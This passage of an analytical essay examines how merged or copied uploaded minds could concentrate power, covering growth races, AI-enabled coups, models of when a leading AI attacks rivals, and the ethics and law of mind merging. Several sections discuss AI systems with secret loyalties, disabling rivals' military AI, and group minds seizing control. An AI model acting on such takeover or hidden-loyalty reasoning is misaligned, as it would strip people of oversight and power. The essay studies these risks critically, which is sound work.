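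A mind that wants to preserve a landmark would also be a more attractive partner. Sotala and Valpola point out that preferences gain an advantage if others can accept them without giving up much, and almost any mind could promise to leave one building standing. A pure replicator wants all resources for itself, so it counts anything it gives a partner as a loss. If merging brings large benefits, minds with modest goals could gain more of them, which could easily make up for the resources spent on maintaining a landmark.

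### Minds that outsource their functions

Bostrom's 2004 essay describes a future in which selection breaks minds into parts. An upload that needs arithmetic could rent a specialised program instead of doing the sums itself. It could rent another for language, and eventually one that had studied its goals and made its decisions for it. Uploads that insisted on doing everything themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, might enjoy it but would be less efficient, and competition would make them rarer. The result might be an economy of specialised programs, none of which resembled a person.

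A mind can gain abilities by renting them or by merging with another mind, but renting is easier to reverse. A client pays only for the hours it uses, can change suppliers, and doesn't have to bargain over anyone's preferences. Thousands of clients can also share the cost of training one program. At subsistence wages these savings could be decisive, because a mind that merges with a physicist has to pay for the physicist's whole brain even when it doesn't need physics.

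Renting works badly when the client doesn't know what to ask for, which was the economist's original reason for merging with the physicist. But a supplier could offer a program that followed the economist's work and flagged anything it recognised. This light link might provide much of the benefit of merging with far fewer of the drawbacks.

If Bostrom is right, selection would still favour minds that care little about keeping themselves whole. An upload that hands its language and decisions to hired programs gives up at least as much of itself as one that merges with a friend. Sotala and Valpola could therefore be right that competition would weaken people's sense of identity, even if hardly anyone merged.

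## How an advantage could become concentrated power

The argument's last premise is that a few group minds would come to hold most of the power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Success in the market doesn't guarantee this ability, because a lineage of uploads could do most of the world's work and still take orders from whoever owns the machines it runs on.

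### Numbers, wages and ownership

If uploads keep copying themselves until wages barely cover the rent on hardware, even the lineage with the most copies may have no money to spare. Suppose a million copies of a bookkeeper each earn $20 an hour and pay $20 an hour for the machines they run on. Working day and night, they would pay about $175 billion a year in rent and have nothing left to invest or spend on politics. Most of the influence would go to the owner of the machines, who could also switch off any copy that missed a payment.

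A lineage could gain more by limiting how many copies it makes. If no rival could do the bookkeeping for less than $30 an hour, half a million copies could charge almost that much and keep about $44 billion a year between them, which they could use to buy their own hardware. Shulman's loyal copies could keep to such a limit without a court to enforce it.

A merged mind could be hard to replace if it combined knowledge that no other mind had. But because it would be software, a thief could run a stolen copy and charge less for the same work.

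A few companies already control much of the relevant hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. If uploads arrived in a market like this, a few hardware owners might collect much of the gain from merging, even if they didn't merge themselves.

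### Outgrowing everyone else

When economies grow fast, a small difference in their growth rates can soon make one much larger than the other. Suppose two economies start out equal, and merged minds let one double every four weeks while the other doubles every five. After a year, the faster economy has doubled 13 times and the slower one 10.4 times, so the faster one is about six times as large (2^2.6).

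| Weeks | Faster economy's size relative to the slower | Faster economy's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 1.6 times | 61% |
| 26 | 2.5 times | 71% |
| 52 | 6.1 times | 86% |
| 104 | 37 times | 97% |

The gap in growth rates has to last, though. If the slower economy copied the faster one's methods after 13 weeks, both would double every four weeks from then on, and the leader's share would stay at 61%.

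Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a case in which the leading country pulls further ahead even though every country has the same technology. Once an economy can turn its output into more workers, its growth may speed up as it gets bigger. In Forethought's simple model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one country starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, the second reaches only 60 by the time the first reaches 120, and only 96 by the time the first reaches 480. The leader's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 83%.

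Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. A country with a quarter of the world's output could not outgrow the others if they traded with one another, because together they would be the larger economy. The leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies. It would also have to keep its technology from spreading, even though its own companies would want to sell it abroad and much of the manufacturing might take place in other countries. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop others from copying it.

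A single company would also have to build up physical capital, because thinking alone does not produce most goods. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion over the same nine months. Forethought first estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI matches human abilities, but now considers faster doubling more plausible. A merged mind much cleverer than its rivals would also need time to build factories.

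Even a country that outgrew the others might lose its lead once technology reached its limits and the others caught up. Forethought suggests the country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while still ahead. The Earth receives only about a billionth of the sun's energy, so whoever controlled the rest would be very hard to overtake.

### From wealth to government

The wealthy can influence a government more easily when it needs little from anyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend on their citizens less, and their rulers can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing the money with them. If AIs did nearly all the work and generated nearly all the tax revenue, other states would have the same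 reason to neglect their citizens. Even without a coup or an end to elections, people's votes could matter less and less.

The same could happen with uploads, merged or not. But people could lose power without a few minds gaining it. If ten thousand rival lineages each paid 0.01% of a country's taxes, none could pressure the government by threatening to leave, but a group mind that paid half the taxes could. In the oil comparison, the oil field funds the state but cannot bargain with it. Similarly, if the government owned the hardware and could stop a group mind from leaving, the country's rulers, rather than the group mind, might gain most of the power.

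Armed force is a more direct way to gain control. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove the need for many people to cooperate in a coup. A leader might have AI systems that obeyed only that leader, or someone might build secret loyalties into systems that a government later used. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that a country or company with much better hackers could take over or disable another's military AI. A small force might be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

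These routes require loyal workers, and copies could fill that role without merging. 80,000 Hours also points out that no existing institution makes all the important decisions, so even a coup in the most powerful country would leave much of the world outside the plotters' control.

### War, police and treaties

Shulman's account of how superorganisms could gain military and political control also relies on loyalty rather than joined brains. It begins with two powers, either of which could completely destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. If the attackers care about their own survival, a 90% chance of death is a strong reason to keep the peace. Shulman argues that for a superorganism, losing 90% of its members would be no worse than the deletions it carries out every day, because it could use the spoils of war to build hardware for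 new copies. If it doubled every four weeks, it would return to its original size in a little over 13 weeks.

This assumes that enough industry survives to build the hardware. Retaliation that destroyed chip factories and power stations could set the group back by years, and a defender could also target the stored minds from which the group makes new copies. The copies may not fear death, but they still care about the group's aims, so a threat to those aims could deter them. But a group known to accept huge losses might win concessions without a war. A merged mind might be less willing to accept such losses, because if it spread its memory over ten sites and lost nine, the remainder might be unable to function without complete backups.

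Inside a country, a superorganism could copy one saved mind billions of times to staff the army, the police and the civil service, replacing the copies before their loyalties could drift. Shulman suggests there might be one copy for each of the other residents, enough to watch everyone closely. The copies could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but they could also maintain a permanent tyranny.

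Kulveit and colleagues note that rulers have always depended on security forces whose members can refuse an order. Soldiers copied from one template would weaken this check even if the template had a conscience. If each of 100 soldiers independently had a 10% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, the chance that all of them would fire is about 1 in 38,000. If 100 copies in the same situation all made the same choice, that chance would be 90%. The ruler could also test one copy in a staged version of the event and choose another template if it refused. Uniformity would also put the ruler at risk, because a lie that turned one copy against the government might turn them all.

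Shulman's proposal for treaties shows how several superorganisms could form a single power. Two countries that distrust each other might both want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither would let the other's inspectors move freely through its laboratories. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams made up of copies from each country's ruling lineage. The teams would run inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code anyone can check. All the members could examine the incoming data, and each would have its own way to warn the world of a violation. Their messages would be public and too short to conceal secret information. The teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting any secrets they had seen, so a country could admit them without helping its rivals plan an attack.

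With enough of these teams, many superorganisms could enforce common rules everywhere and so form a singleton, while each kept its own aims in other matters. But checking the program's code would not reveal a flaw in the chips it ran on, and inspectors could not search a laboratory they didn't know about. If they forgot everything after each visit, they might also miss cheating that could be detected only by comparing several visits, unless they could safely keep some record.

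Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form, which raises the risk of one with terrible values. But a singleton could also prevent ruinous competition. If falling slightly behind meant losing the means to live, uploads might have to accept any change that made them more productive, even one that could drive them mad or alter their values. Groups competing to settle space could use almost all their resources to travel faster, leaving little for lives worth living. Shulman therefore suggests selecting and testing the first uploads carefully, so that any singleton they later formed would have better aims.

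### How large one organisation could grow

The treaty scheme leaves several lineages in existence. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) describes how copies of a single AI might instead run an entire economy.

Large firms can spread fixed costs over more customers, and they can avoid the double markup that arises when one monopoly sells to another. Suppose a miller produces flour for $20 a sack and a baker turns each sack into one batch of bread, with no other costs. At a price of *P* dollars, customers buy 100 − *P* batches. The miller makes the most profit by charging $60 a sack, and the baker then does best by charging $80 a batch. They sell 20 batches and make $1,200 between them. If they merge, the mill can pass flour to the bakery at its cost of $20, and the most profitable price for bread falls from $80 to $60. They then sell 40 batches and make $1,600.

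But firms stop growing, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If managing the combined business cost more than the extra $400, the miller and the baker would do better separately. Dai argues that much of this cost exists because people want different things. Owners have to monitor managers, employees withhold information, and departments pursue their own interests. If all the workers were AIs that shared the chief executive's aims, nearly all of these costs would disappear. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control everything. A country that recognised this might nationalise its whole economy, put one AI in charge, and outcompete countries that refused to.

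Minds with shared aims would still have to find out what the others were doing, which would limit how large a group could usefully grow. If each mind spends 1% of its time on each of the others, the group's output peaks at about 50 minds. If three-quarters of that time goes on problems caused by differing aims, removing those problems would raise the peak to about 200. A closer link between the minds could raise it further.

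Replying to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that successful organisms and organisations tend to enforce shared values on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. If copying makes it easier to share values, Hanson expects units a bit larger than today's, but he sees no reason for them to grow until one spans the world.

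The historical pattern is weaker evidence about uploads, since nobody in history could copy a loyal worker. But Hanson is right that lower costs don't by themselves imply unlimited size. How much this limits concentration depends on whether we consider companies or countries. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world output, so even if companies became ten times larger, there would be room for more than ten of them. The largest national economy already produces about a quarter of world output. If it became a little more than three times as large relative to the rest, it would produce over half, which is the threshold that matters in Forethought's model.

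Dai's argument also depends on some countries being ahead of others. If every large country could put copies of an AI in charge, all of them would become more efficient, and none would necessarily gain an advantage over the rest.

### One dominant power or several

With several group minds of similar strength, it matters whether the leader can disable its rivals before they can protect themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this for advanced AIs in a draft paper. One AI becomes powerful first and starts to prepare an attack. A rival reaches the same stage after some lag and prepares a defence. The leader wins if

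attack time < lag + defence time

For example, suppose the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack and its rival needs 15 days to prepare a defence. A rival that is 10 days behind will be safe on day 25, but one that is 20 days behind won't be ready until day 35, and the leader will win.

This calculation assumes that the leader will attack whenever it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider an AI that weighs its chance of success against the cost of failure. If it values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 0, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 50%. But if it values a failed attack at 40, perhaps because it can easily replace what it loses, it should attack whenever its chance is above about 17%. This makes Shulman's superorganisms dangerous, because their indifference to casualties would lead them to start wars that other minds would avoid.

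More rivals make dominance harder. A leader with an 80% chance of defeating each rival, independently of the others, has about a 33% chance of defeating five and an 11% chance of defeating ten. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI is more likely to defend itself than to attack if it doesn't know whether it is in the lead, because a secret rival might strike first.

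A fast-growing economy works against this balance, because a rival only a few weeks behind could be half the leader's size. If knowledge spreads quickly, lags will be shorter and there may be more competitors. Merging could shorten or lengthen these lags. Software that anyone can copy would help rivals catch up, but if two living brains needed years to adapt to each other, rivals could not quickly catch up by spending more.

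Rival group minds could also end a balance of power by agreement. If several of them combined their goals, as *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* expects AIs to be able to do, they would become one power without a war. Outsiders would then lose the protection they had when the group minds kept one another in check.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several powers would probably be safer for humanity than one. If each AI had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner would have only a 10% chance of being friendly. Among a hundred survivors, about ten would probably be friendly, and people might also find allies among the rest. They acknowledge that this could be worse than a single power if the survivors fought constantly. Shulman worries more that, even in peacetime, the friendly minds might not stay friendly if kindness put them at a competitive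 disadvantage.

### Who holds power inside a group mind

In a world with one group mind, influence could still be spread evenly among people or concentrated in one person. If a billion people merged with equal bargaining weights, one mind would make all the decisions, but no single person's aims would dominate. If one founder held 60% of the weight and the other members shared the rest, the mind might act almost as if the founder were its dictator.

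In a group with separate streams of thought, members might still be able to argue, vote or leave. Once they had fully merged, no separate members would remain to object, and the former members would influence the merged mind only through the preferences they had brought to it. Shared preferences would reinforce one another, even if the people who held them had never met. If a hundred lawyers merged and each one's preferences counted equally, the resulting mind might still almost always serve the aims that sixty of them had shared.

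Whoever controls the hardware could override all of this. An owner could cut the link between members, alter their weights, or copy the mind and sell the copies. The saved states that make uploads so productive would also let the owner reset the mind after it refused a request, so that it forgot the refusal, and ask again in different words until it agreed.

Control can also be less visible. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a situation in which officials still sign every decision, but the computer systems beneath them determine which policies are possible. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a fictional council that directs America's AI. An AI company holds only three of the nine seats, but its systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. The company's executives don't need to seize the council because its decisions already favor them. A supplier could have the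 same kind of control over a merged mind if it ran the index to the mind's memories and decided which ones came up first.

Governments have long guarded against coups by dividing armed force between rival organisations. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that the equivalent for computers works only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. A merged mind might keep backups with three companies, each able to restore it if the other two turned against it. But if all three bought their electricity from the same supplier, that supplier alone could block every recovery.

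## What would be lost, and whether merging could be restricted

Even if nobody exploited a merged mind, making it might end the lives of the people who joined. Sotala and Valpola discuss two people, Albert and Bob, who merge into "Albob". Albob remembers doing what each of them did, so Albob may well feel like both. Whether Albert and Bob are still alive depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and philosophers disagree about that.

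### Who survives a merger

One family of theories holds that people survive through psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits. Albob continues both chains, so some of these theories imply that Albob is both Albert and Bob, though others may also require their original thought processes to carry on. But Albob can't be identical to both in the usual sense, because Albert and Bob would then have been the same person before they met. Other versions avoid this contradiction by adding that a person survives only if nobody else is also continuous with the later person. Albert and Bob are both continuous with Albob, so on these versions Albob is someone new, and Albert and Bob no longer exist.

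The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* also covers animalism, the view that each person is a human animal. On this view, if surgeons wired Albert's and Bob's living brains together, both would survive, whatever happened to their minds, because both animals would still be alive. Madden's *Personal Identity and the Self* discusses conjoined twins and split-brain patients as problem cases for animalism. Albob would be another, with two animals and perhaps only one thinker. If Albert and Bob were uploads, merging them would also kill no animal.

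According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Parfit cared more about psychological connection than about strict identity. He found it less absurd to call fusion death than to call splitting in two death, because fusion destroys some of each person's psychology. But enough of it would remain, especially with a well-chosen partner, that "death" still seemed the wrong word. Parfit (1987) admitted that a related conclusion, that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, was hard to believe.

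If survival comes in degrees, the size of the merger matters. With equal bargaining weights, Albert would have half the influence in a merger with Bob and a billionth in a merger of a billion people. Albert's memories might survive in both, but Albert's character would have almost no effect on the larger mind.

The speed of a merger may matter too. Zohny and Savulescu, in *When Two Become One*, argue that a sudden merger could cut the direct links between a person's earlier and later psychology, which would be a kind of death. In a gradual merger, those links might hold and both people might survive.

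Whether a forced merger is murder depends on an unsettled dispute, but a court could punish the attacker without settling it. Even if Albert survived, the attacker would have taken away his privacy and perhaps his ability ever to refuse anything again. The dispute matters more to volunteers, who need to know whether merging would change how they live or kill them.

### The case for a hivemind society

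Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020), argue that losing separate minds could be good. They imagine a polite version of the Borg that visits Earth and lets each person choose whether to join.

Danaher and Petersen use "hivemind" in a broad sense for any group whose members together form a further agent that matters morally. In their narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the group and no longer matter separately. Danaher and Petersen measure the many degrees between these on two scales. Rational unity means sharing beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. Phenomenological unity means sharing experiences, such as feeling the same touch. Couples and good teams can have a lot of rational unity without sharing any experience, and so could Shulman's superorganisms. The Hogan twins seem to share sensations while often wanting different things.

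Danaher and Petersen begin by arguing that people should accept that some of their current values may be wrong, including the Western emphasis on the individual. Moral beliefs change a lot over time. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s, for example, would probably have supported slavery, colonialism and legal torture. The Western emphasis on the individual took centuries to develop, and many Buddhists deny that there is a lasting self.

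They also expect the change to feel less alien than it sounds. People already share pictures and thoughts online. An implant might let a grandmother watch through a parent's eyes as a baby takes its first steps, and a better implant might let people share emotions. Each advance could seem good by people's existing values, even if the end result was very different from where they started.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The moral changes that Danaher and Petersen list mostly gave individuals more protection, so they are little evidence that concern for individuals is the next mistake to correct. Doubt about one's values is also a reason to keep alternatives available. If everyone merged permanently, no separate people would remain to judge whether merging had been a mistake.

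Their argument for desirability appeals to four things that people already value:

- **Intimacy.** Separate minds can get only so close, and shared experience would remove the barrier.
- **Achievement.** Hard problems increasingly need groups, and some scientific papers are beyond the full understanding of any one author.
- **Impartiality.** People who no longer saw themselves as separate would have less reason to favour themselves.
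- **Meaning.** Members would belong to something larger than themselves, which might also outlive any human body.

The point about achievement depends on merged minds outperforming teams and copies, and the evidence for that is mixed. Impartiality within a merged mind need not extend to outsiders, and *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that collective minds could be partial too. A longer life benefits Albert only if he survives the merger.

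Danaher and Petersen then answer three objections. Some philosophers think people can't stop being individuals. Christine Korsgaard argues that the drives in one body have to settle on a single course of action, which makes each body a single agent. Tim Christie argues that people are separate organisms and that morality has to fit this fact. Danaher and Petersen reply that people already build cultures that nobody fully understands, much as bees build hives, and that some people, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, have little sense of being one self over time. They add that technology could remove the physical separation that both arguments depend on, and that a hivemind might be one very large individual and keep much of what people value about individuality.

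Critics can also point to communist and nationalist regimes that put the group above its members and caused enormous suffering. Danaher and Petersen, who reject the use of force, answer that those regimes used it and that they wanted equality or ethnic purity, not a shared mind. They add that such projects may have failed because people could not stop being separate. But if separateness helped people resist those regimes, merging minds would remove that protection.

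The last objection is that nobody can validly consent to merge, just as nobody can validly consent to slavery. Danaher and Petersen think slavery is tragic partly because slaves keep their sense of self but not their freedom. In their view, members who keep their individuality in a hivemind should be free to leave. If members lose their individuality, merging is more like assisted dying, and anyone who accepts that people can consent to assisted dying should accept that they can consent to merging. Danaher and Petersen suggest trying moderate degrees of union before doing anything irreversible.

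### The case for separate minds

In a 2021 exchange with Danaher, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued against merging and defended the value of individuality. Love is one example of what might be lost. When Bob loves Albert, part of what Albert values is that someone else, who could have felt otherwise, cares about him. If they merged into Albob, Albob's concern for himself would be no substitute. Gratitude, forgiveness and being talked out of a mistake by a friend also need two people. Danaher and Petersen think nothing in the idea of intimacy requires lovers to stop short of complete union. But a light link between their minds could bring lovers much closer without putting these goods at risk.

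Merging might also reduce the amount of happiness in the world. If Albert and Bob each enjoy a concert, there are two enjoyable experiences. If they merged into a mind with a single stream of experience, there would be only one, and it would have to be twice as enjoyable to make up the difference. A merged mind with several streams might avoid this loss.

People could lose autonomy long before their minds merge completely. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a patient, Sarah, who links herself to her partner with home-made devices. Whenever she starts to doubt the relationship, he secretly stimulates her brain to make her feel more attached, and she takes the feeling for her own. In a deeper merger, one mind might control everything the pair says and does. Software that logged each partner's use of the link could make this abuse easier to prove than abuse in ordinary relationships, unless the abuser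 hacked the log.

Even with these losses, not every merger would be a catastrophe. If a few people merged and the rest could carry on as before, the world would have one more way to live. The greater danger, which Bostrom described, is that competition gradually eliminates what people value. Merged minds that still enjoyed music and cared about others would preserve some of it. The outcome would be worst if competition removed those traits too and no separate minds were left to start again.

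### Who would be responsible

Suppose the economist and the physicist merge, borrow money for hardware and then split. Sotala and Valpola ask whether either of them would owe the debt, and compare this to the uncertainty over whether a contract binds all the personalities of someone with dissociative identity disorder. A lender could protect itself by making both accept the whole debt before they merged, as business partners often do, but it would be harder to settle in advance who is to blame for what the merged mind does.

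Lyreskog and colleagues argue that the usual accounts of acting together don't fit linked brains. On Michael Bratman's account, people act jointly when each intends that they act together and all of them know this. But Lyreskog and colleagues think the monkeys that steered a virtual arm together in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiment didn't know that the others existed. People could likewise solve a problem as a group without feeling part of one. In *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us*, Lyreskog adds that they might not know whether they were working with a person or a computer.

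Lyreskog and colleagues classify these technologies by how directly they act on the brain and how many ways information flows:

| Type | Connection | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DigiMind | Ordinary communication, such as a group chat | Little that is new |
| NetMind | Software combines input from many people, without direct brain links | Perhaps nobody recognises the decision as their own |
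| UniMind | Direct brain links between a few people | A new entity may exist only while they are connected |
| MacroMind | Direct links in all directions among many people and at least one AI | All of the above, and members may come and go |

If two people commit a crime as a UniMind and then disconnect, they might be guilty together or separately, or the guilty party might no longer exist. Lyreskog and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone could take the mind apart. If no one could, it has to count as one individual, but otherwise its members could answer for whatever they intended or could have foreseen. This is a sensible starting point, but criminals could exploit it by making their merger irreversible, so that a court had one defendant instead of twenty. Uploads could also copy the merged mind after the crime, leaving the court with thousands of equally guilty defendants.

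### Consent when refusal is costly

Danaher and Petersen's defence assumes that people can say no. Suppose an upload pays $20 an hour for its hardware, and competition from merged minds cuts its earnings to $18 an hour. If it has $1,000 in savings, it can cover the shortfall for 500 hours, about three weeks, before it has to merge or shut down. Nobody has threatened it, and it may understand the agreement perfectly. According to an essay in Nautilus, people already use this pressure to promote a related idea, merging with AI, as a way for workers to avoid being outmoded.

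An upload's consent to merging should carry some weight. People take dangerous jobs because they need the money, and treating their agreement as worthless would only take away an option. But societies refuse to enforce some agreements, such as selling oneself into slavery, and set minimum terms for others because desperate people will accept almost anything. Uploads considering a merger need at least as much protection as workers, since a worker who hates a job can quit, but an upload who merges may no longer exist to change his mind.

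Competition could also push everyone into a merger that nobody wanted. Suppose separate uploads earn $30 an hour if nobody merges, and each would pay $5 an hour to stay separate. The first to merge earns $40. Once everyone has merged, competition brings earnings back to $30, and anyone who stayed separate would earn only $15. The table shows earnings, minus the $5 loss for those who merge.

| An upload's choice | If the others stay separate | If the others merge |
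| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay separate | $30 | $15 |
| Merge | $35 | $25 |

Each upload does better by merging, whatever the others do, but when they all merge, each ends up with $25 instead of $30, so they would have good reason to vote for a ban. But if merging made them productive enough that each still earned $40 after everyone had merged, each would end up with $35, and a ban would make them worse off.

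A government could make it affordable to refuse merging by paying the hardware rent of any upload that stayed separate. At $20 an hour, this would cost about $175,000 a year per upload. An upload that made a million copies of itself could claim $175 billion a year, so the subsidy would work only with a limit on copying.

Even a person under no pressure may not know enough to consent to merging, because it could change the values they would use to judge it. Zohny and Savulescu consider whether instructions written in advance could help. Albert might direct doctors to disconnect the link if his core values changed, but Albob, the merged mind, might like the new values and refuse. They compare this to the case of a woman whose implant for Parkinson's disease changes her personality, and who then turns down an adjustment that would restore the old one. They conclude that advance instructions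 are poorly suited to such cases.

### What the law covers now

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance under which people should keep control of their minds and bodies. It covers the technology from design to disposal and addresses companies and researchers as well as states, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* (2025) reports that it contains more than 100 recommendations, some on speculative practices such as marketing to people in their dreams.

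CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that UNESCO's guidance urges countries to prevent misuse in commercial and employment settings, which could include pressure on workers to merge. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) names coercion and military use among the risks of neurotechnology, which it describes as devices and systems that measure, analyse or influence the human nervous system. That description covers exocortices and wires between brains, but it would not cover merging or copying uploads, because uploads have no nervous system.

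Binding laws on neurotechnology have so far focused on data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and data drawn from it, and Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. These laws can limit what companies do with recordings of someone's brain, but they were not written for two people who want to share everything. Uploads have a more basic problem, because the law treats software as property. Unless that changed, a court might treat the forced merger of two uploads as tampering with someone's files.

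### Possible limits and how rivalry could undo them

Consent rules could ban forced mergers and require a waiting period before minds merge, which would protect unwilling people. But if the argument about competition is right, a few willing minds that can copy themselves would be enough for group minds to outcompete individuals, and the rules would do little to slow this. Sotala and Valpola point out that merging could help with espionage and battlefield coordination, so a government might also waive the rules for its own staff in a crisis.

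A right to leave would make mergers less permanent and could let members break up a group mind that had become too powerful. Zohny and Savulescu see no reason why anyone should have to go on sharing their experiences, though the other partner's interests would count too. But Sotala and Valpola don't know whether merged minds can split, or whether there is a point after which splitting causes serious damage. If the members have become one stream of thought, there is also no separate person left to use the right.

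One solution would be to separate the members regularly and ask each whether to continue. A day apart every month would take up about 3% of their working time, more than enough to cancel a 1% competitive edge. Firms and countries that skipped the separation would then pull ahead. Uploads could instead keep copies of themselves from before the merger, but restoring Albert's copy would bring him back without anything learned since.

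Caps on copying would interrupt selection by stopping successful minds from spending their earnings on more copies. They would also restrain superorganisms, which rules about merging would not cover. Copies are easy to hide in storage, but running millions of them takes data centres that inspectors could find. A cap would also have to limit how many members a mind could absorb, or merged minds could grow by recruitment. A country that capped copying while its rivals did not would be at a serious disadvantage, since a rival that grew only slightly faster could soon be several times its size.

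A ban on merging would act earlier, by blocking the link between minds. It would be hard to write because electrodes that could join two people might also restore speech or movement. It would also be hard to enforce on uploads running on private computers. Sotala and Valpola expect such laws to have little effect if merging offers great advantages and is difficult to police. A country that feared a rival's secret programme might start its own. Governments could instead review large mergers of minds as they review mergers of companies. This would allow small unions while limiting the concentration of power, but governments would be tempted to exempt their national champions.

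Shulman proposes selecting the first uploads for benevolence, which aims to change who wins the competition without removing any step of it. The choice could matter a great deal if, as Hanson expects, copies of a small number of people fill most jobs. But those copies would still face selection pressure, and a page on the Alignment Forum describes the resulting drift away from human goals as an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Rivalry between laboratories could also undermine the initial choice. If one laboratory spent a year testing candidates for kindness and another tested only for productivity, the second laboratory's uploads would have a year to copy themselves before the kinder ones arrived.
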